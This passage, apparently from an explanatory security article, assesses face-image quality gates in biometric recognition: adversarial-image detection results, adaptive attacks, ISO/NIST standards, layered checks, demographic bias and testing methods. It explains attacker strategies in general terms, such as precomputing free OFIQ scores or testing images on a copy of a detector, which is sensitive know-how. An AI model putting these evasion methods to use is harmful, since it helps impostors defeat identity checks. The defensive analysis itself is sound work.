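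The results also depend on how common the attacks are. The organisers report an F1-score for each entry, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. These scores and the error rates imply about 1.9 clean images for each adversarial one, so roughly a third of the test images were attacks, and about 94% of BioLab-0's alarms were correct. With 10 attacks among 10,000 images, as in the passport example, BioLab-0 would catch all 10 on average but also flag about 350 genuine people, so only 3% of its alarms would be correct. Team-Roma's entry would catch nine attacks and flag about 43 genuine people. It finished behind BioLab-0 but might be the better choice for many operators.

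An attack that lays a grid of black lines over the face was the hardest for every detector to catch. Team-Roma's AUC on it was only 0.773, though the BioLab and Polish Samurai entries stayed above 0.93. The top entries detected most of the other attacks almost perfectly. The grid was also one of the more effective attacks. In the competition's other track, which tested recognition models under attack, it succeeded against the winning model 71% of the time. That model defended better against an impersonation attack that uses fine pixel changes, which succeeded 6% of the time.

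A quality gate might reject a face with black lines across it, because the damage is visible. Using the gate with the detector could then catch more attack images than either would alone, with the gate rejecting crude damage and the detector finding fine patterns. The competition included no quality gate, so this is a guess.

### Did the attackers know about the detector?

Neither the competition nor Fu and Damer's study included an adaptive attack. The competition's organisers made the adversarial images using a publicly available ArcFace model as a stand-in for the recognition system, and did not take the detectors into account. Fu and Damer's morphs came from existing tools that weren't designed to keep quality scores high.

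*AdvQDet* (2024) includes adaptive attacks, some by attackers who know every detail of the detector. In one test, six attacks used a strategy designed to evade this type of defence. The detector caught all six within an average of three queries and reduced their success rate to zero. But it looks for the series of related queries that some attacks send to a model, not at quality scores, so it can't help against somebody who prepares an image elsewhere and submits it once.

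Any fixed detector is seriously vulnerable to an attacker who can test images on a copy of it beforehand. *Neural Fingerprints for Adversarial Attack Detection* (2024) gives the example of a detector that catches 99.9% of adversarial images. An attacker with a copy can make a few thousand images, test them privately and submit only the few that pass, so the real system never receives the ones it would catch. The paper proposes creating a large family of detectors and choosing one at random for each image, so that the attacker can't know in advance which images will pass.

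A quality score used as a detector is easier to defeat in this way, because far more images pass to begin with. With the MagFace threshold from FRLL, 34% of the OpenCV morphs pass, so an attacker choosing among unrelated morphs would need to check about three on average to find one that passes. The search could take longer with several versions of the same morph, because their scores would probably be similar. But OFIQ is free software, so an attacker can compute the score of any image before submitting it.

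## What security does a quality check add?

Even an attacker who can compute quality scores in advance has to submit an image that passes the check. This rules out the crudest attacks and makes some others harder.

### What a gate can stop

Somebody who wants to avoid a match can look away from the camera, cover part of their face or smear the lens. A quality check rejects the picture whether or not the fault is deliberate. The best official evidence is *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 11* (Yang, Grother and colleagues, 2024), which tests whether software can detect specific faults. The April 2024 edition used 8,000 images to test resolution, 6,000 for motion blur, 250 each for underexposure and overexposure, and 30 for covered faces. It concludes only that all the algorithms have "some success", and 30 images are too few to say much about covered faces.

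The algorithm that OFIQ uses to estimate head pose misjudged the angle by 11.3 degrees on average in a set of 11,338 images of people turning to look at a target on one side. A quality check based on this algorithm should catch a profile view but may miss a slight turn.

A gate can also keep poor images out of the enrolled database. NIST's *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Quality* calls database quality critical wherever a system keeps an image as its reference for later comparisons. This also matters for security, because a person who enrols with a deliberately bad photograph could apply again under another name, and a search for duplicates might not connect the two records. But a gate doesn't protect the database against the StableMorph morphs, which on average had higher quality scores than genuine photographs.

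The evidence that a quality check limits how far an attacker can alter an image comes from Cao and colleagues' pipeline test, where keeping the quality score high more than doubled the average number of queries their attack needed. However, a check restricts only the alterations that affect its score. The filter that Ibrahim and colleagues tested on closed-circuit footage calculates its score only from the positions of facial landmarks, so a pattern that leaves the landmarks in place can't change the score, however bad it makes the image look.

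Ibrahim and colleagues' results also suggest an indirect benefit, which could matter more against impersonation. When the filter removed poor pictures, the average similarity between people's new pictures and their own reference pictures rose from 0.66 to 0.76. The matcher's threshold was 0.5. An operator could therefore raise the threshold without refusing many more genuine users, and an impersonator would then need a closer match. This is only a possibility, because the study reports no false match rates. The footage is private and several authors work for a private company, so an independent test would be useful.

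### What the standards and official tests cover

The current international standard on face image quality is ISO/IEC 29794-5, *Information technology — Biometric sample quality — Part 5* (2025). Its stated aim is to reduce recognition errors due to image quality. It defines an overall score from 0 to 100 and separate measures of faults such as poor exposure, blur and covered eyes. No clause is devoted to attacks. The introduction describes systems that check quality on a server some time after capture, and assumes that nobody tampers with the image on the way.

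ISO/IEC lists this edition as due for revision, and a working group has drafted the next one. ISO/IEC's description of the planned scope doesn't mention attacks either. The scope covers software that inspects exactly one image, and it sets no requirements for evaluating how well quality algorithms perform.

*Overview presentation* (2024), from Germany's federal office for information security (BSI), describes OFIQ as software for assessing face images used in recognition, for example at borders. *Report of the Ad Hoc Group on Demographic Variability* (Busch, Doersch and colleagues, 2024) says OFIQ's developers chose MagFace for the overall score because discarding the images it scored lowest reduced false non-matches the most across 15 leading recognition algorithms. This result supports using MagFace for recognition but doesn't show whether it helps against attacks.

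NIST's quality tests use the same criterion. The April 2024 edition of the fault-detection test lists 29 sets of images, none of them attack images. Biometric Update's *Daon, Pixel in image quality pole positions* reports that the quality tests resumed in September 2025 and that algorithms are gradually getting better at predicting recognition failures. An algorithm could rank higher in these tests without getting better at stopping attacks.

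NIST's *FRTE Demographics* gives a reason to expect quality checks to help little against impersonation. False matches arise mainly because two people's faces are alike, and they occur "in images of pristine quality". These false matches are accidental, but they show that a high-quality image can still match the wrong person.

ISO/IEC 30107, the standard on presentation attack detection, defines APCER and BPCER. It calls for APCER to be reported separately for each type of artefact, so that good results on prints can't hide a weakness against masks. But it covers artefacts shown to the camera, not image files altered afterwards. An operator could therefore buy a quality algorithm and an anti-spoofing model that both did well in official tests and still not know how the quality score responds to an adversarial image.

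### Three checks in a row

Operators often defend a weak check as one layer among several. Suppose a system has an anti-spoofing model, a quality gate and a matcher, and each of them passes 10% of attack images when tested alone. If their errors are independent, the share that passes all three is

$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.001,$$

or 0.1%. If the same images fool all three, the share is 10%, a hundred times higher. The general formula is

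$$P(\text{all}) = P(1)\,P(2 \mid 1)\,P(3 \mid 1, 2),$$

where $P(2 \mid 1)$ is the share of images passing the second check among those that passed the first. Independence means that passing one check doesn't make an image any more likely to pass the next.

The table follows 1,000 attack images. In the middle row, 50 carefully made images pass every check, and each of the other 950 has an independent chance of about 5.3% of passing each check.

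| Relation between errors | Pass the first check | Pass the first two | Pass all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| 50 images fool every check | 100 | 53 | 50 |
| Same images fool every check | 100 | 100 | 100 |

In every row, each check passes exactly 100 of the 1,000 images when tested alone. Separate tests therefore can't show whether the combined system lets through one attack image or a hundred. The combined system could also let through fewer images than it would if the checks were independent. If every alteration strong enough to fool the matcher also made the image fail the quality check, no image would pass both.

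An attacker who targets all the checks keeps only images that satisfy every one, so the checks all miss the same images. The 10% figure for each check may no longer hold either, since it came from attacks that weren't aimed at that check. Zhou and colleagues' results for a matcher and an anti-spoofing model fit this explanation, because attacks on the matcher alone rarely fooled both, while an attack on both succeeded far more often.

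Combining checks can still help when they make different mistakes. Biometric Update's *NIST unmasks results of presentation attack detection and image defect software testing* reports that NIST combined the results of four of the best anti-spoofing algorithms in its impersonation test, and the combination did better than any one alone. An attacker with copies of all four might reduce that advantage.

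Extra checks also refuse more genuine users. If three checks each refuse 5% of them independently, the system refuses

$$1 - 0.95^3 \approx 14\%.$$

If all three refuse the same people, the total stays at 5%, but those people fail every time.

### What a stricter threshold costs

An operator who finds that too many attack images pass can raise the gate's threshold, but most of the pictures that a strict gate rejects would have matched correctly. In one test of kiosk pictures, NIST sets the matcher so that 1% of genuine comparisons fail, then discards the 20% of pictures with the lowest quality scores. Even if the discarded pictures included every failure, about 19 out of 20 of them would have matched. The share can be higher, because the algorithms don't always give low scores to the pictures that fail.

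The standards define the incorrect sample discard rate as the proportion of images that a quality check rejects although they would have led to a correct match. The incorrect sample accept rate counts accepted images that then fail to match their own subject. Busch and colleagues recommend reporting both rates for each demographic group at each threshold. Neither rate counts accepted images that match somebody else, so a security test needs additional figures.

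Quality checks burden some groups more than others. Busch and colleagues report a NIST analysis of OFIQ's scores on good, front-facing immigration photographs of people from six regions. The overall scores were slightly low for West Africans of both sexes and for East African women. OFIQ also gave high values for underexposure to East and West Africans, and high values for overexposure to East Europeans and East Asians, although the photographs were generally well lit.

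A second analysis in the same report compared quality scores across skin tones in three collections of photographs. It found no noticeable difference in the overall score, but darker skin lowered OFIQ's scores for average brightness and range of brightness. A gate that uses only the overall score may therefore be fairer than one that also sets a minimum for each measure.

Small differences in scores between groups can matter more as the threshold rises. Suppose two groups have average scores of 80 and 77, and the scores in each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. A threshold of 60 rejects 2.3% of the first group and 4.5% of the second. A threshold of 70 rejects 15.9% and 24.2%. The gap grows from about 2 percentage points to more than 8, although the scores haven't changed.

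Discarding low-scoring images can also benefit some demographic groups more than others. Babnik and Štruc (2022), in *Assessing Bias in Face Image Quality Assessment*, tested eight quality methods on 20,000 images of 800 people, balanced by race and sex. They measured how far false non-matches fell within each group as they discarded the lowest-scoring images. The table shows results with the recognition model ArcFace. Lower values are better, and a value of about 1 means discarding images brought no overall benefit.

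| Method | White | Black | Asian | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CR-FIQA | 0.376 | 0.527 | 0.512 | 0.493 |
| MagFace | 0.430 | 0.564 | 0.523 | 0.518 |
| SER-FIQ | 0.438 | 0.576 | 0.572 | 0.539 |
| BRISQUE | 1.094 | 1.067 | 1.010 | 1.044 |

CR-FIQA's figure was 40% higher for Black people than for White people. Differences between men and women were much smaller, at most 13% with this recognition model. BRISQUE, which measures general image quality, varied less between groups but didn't reduce errors. These figures suggest that discarding the same share of pictures improves recognition less for some groups than for others. They don't show how many people in each group a gate would refuse.

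Making a quality check fair to people who wear glasses can make it less secure. Busch and colleagues compared 25 pictures of people wearing glasses with 60 of people without them, and found that OFIQ's measure of face covering counts clear glasses as covering up to about 15% of the face, even when the eyes are visible. To avoid refusing people who wear glasses, they advise operators to set the limit for rejecting a reference photograph at 14.6% covering or higher. They acknowledge that this lets other coverings of the same size through. An adversarial pattern on ordinary-sized frames could therefore pass the check. Busch and colleagues also suggest retraining the measure to ignore clear glasses, which would allow a stricter limit for other objects but still wouldn't catch a pattern on the frames.

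### What belongs beside a gate

A quality check needs an anti-spoofing model as well, because a print or a screen can show a sharp, frontal face. Controlling how pictures are taken helps both. If the operator fixes the lighting, distance and background, genuine pictures vary less, so the quality check can be stricter without refusing as many people. Cao and colleagues found that the two commercial anti-spoofing systems in their study resisted most attempts, which they attribute partly to capture rules.

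Neither measure protects against somebody replacing the image after the camera has taken it. The operator has to secure the path from the camera to the server, for instance with a camera that signs each image and a server that refuses unsigned ones. If users upload their own photographs, there is no such path to protect, so Huang et al. recommend taking a live photograph at registration.

The matcher can also become more robust. Kilany and Mahfouz divide the defences into two kinds. The first is adversarial training, which takes longer than ordinary training and can leave the model open to kinds of attack not included in the training. The second leaves the model unchanged and works on the picture, either by detecting an adversarial image or by removing the alteration. Some systems clean only the pictures that a detector flags, because cleaning every picture can cause more false rejections.

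Operators should also be careful about what they tell a user whose picture fails. In an example from Yang, the software measures an open mouth and the system asks the person to close it. Honest users can follow that advice without seeing the score. An exact score is more useful to an attacker, who can compare two alterations and keep the better one, as Cao and colleagues' attack did with LightQNet scores. Withholding the score has less effect if the gate runs free software such as OFIQ unchanged, because an attacker can run the same software.

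A gate that allows another try after each rejection also gives an attacker more chances. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting through the whole system, the chance that at least one of a hundred attempts succeeds is about 63%. A limit on attempts should therefore count pictures rejected by the gate as well as failed matches. It can't be too tight, because genuine users will sometimes need several tries in bad light. Schlett and colleagues note that operators can track quality over time to find users who consistently produce poor pictures. Operators could also use these records to spot an account with an unusual run of rejections.

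After the last attempt, the system should send the person to a staff member or to another form of identification. That alternative has to be at least as secure as the face check, or an attacker can fail the quality check on purpose to reach it.

### How to test a gate

The owner should first set the system's threshold, then measure how many genuine users pass, in total and in each demographic group. Average scores can hide large differences in pass rates. In an invented example from Busch and colleagues, three groups have average scores of about 72, 84 and 90, and a fairness measure based on those averages gives 0.93 out of 1. But the gap in refusal rates between the most-refused and least-refused groups averages 70 percentage points across the possible thresholds.

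The owner should next test the system on the attack images, each with its unaltered version, at the same threshold. The test should include whichever of prints, digital alterations and morphs the system could face, with separate results for each. Every component must receive the same crop as it would in service. The owner should run the whole system with and without the gate, and count successful attacks as a share of all attack images in each run. The difference between the two shares is the security the gate adds against those attacks.

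Some of the attacks must be adaptive. Comparing an attacker who has a copy of the gate's quality model with one who has a different model would show how much the owner gains by keeping the gate's model secret. A specialist team should run these tests on a copy of the system, with the same limit on attempts as the system in service.

The test also needs enough independent attack images to support its conclusion, and many versions of one picture don't count as independent. If none of 300 such images gets through, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is no higher than 0.1%, the figure for three independent checks, would take about 3,000 images with no successes.

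Even if few attacks succeed, the quality threshold may be wrong, because making another check stricter might stop more attacks for the same number of genuine users refused. Suppose a higher quality threshold would refuse 2% more genuine users and stop 10 more attacks in 1,000, while a stricter anti-spoofing threshold would refuse the same number of users and stop 60 more. The owner should then leave the quality threshold where it is and tighten the anti-spoofing threshold. The better choice may change whenever a supplier updates the quality model, the matcher or the camera, so the owner should repeat the test after each update.
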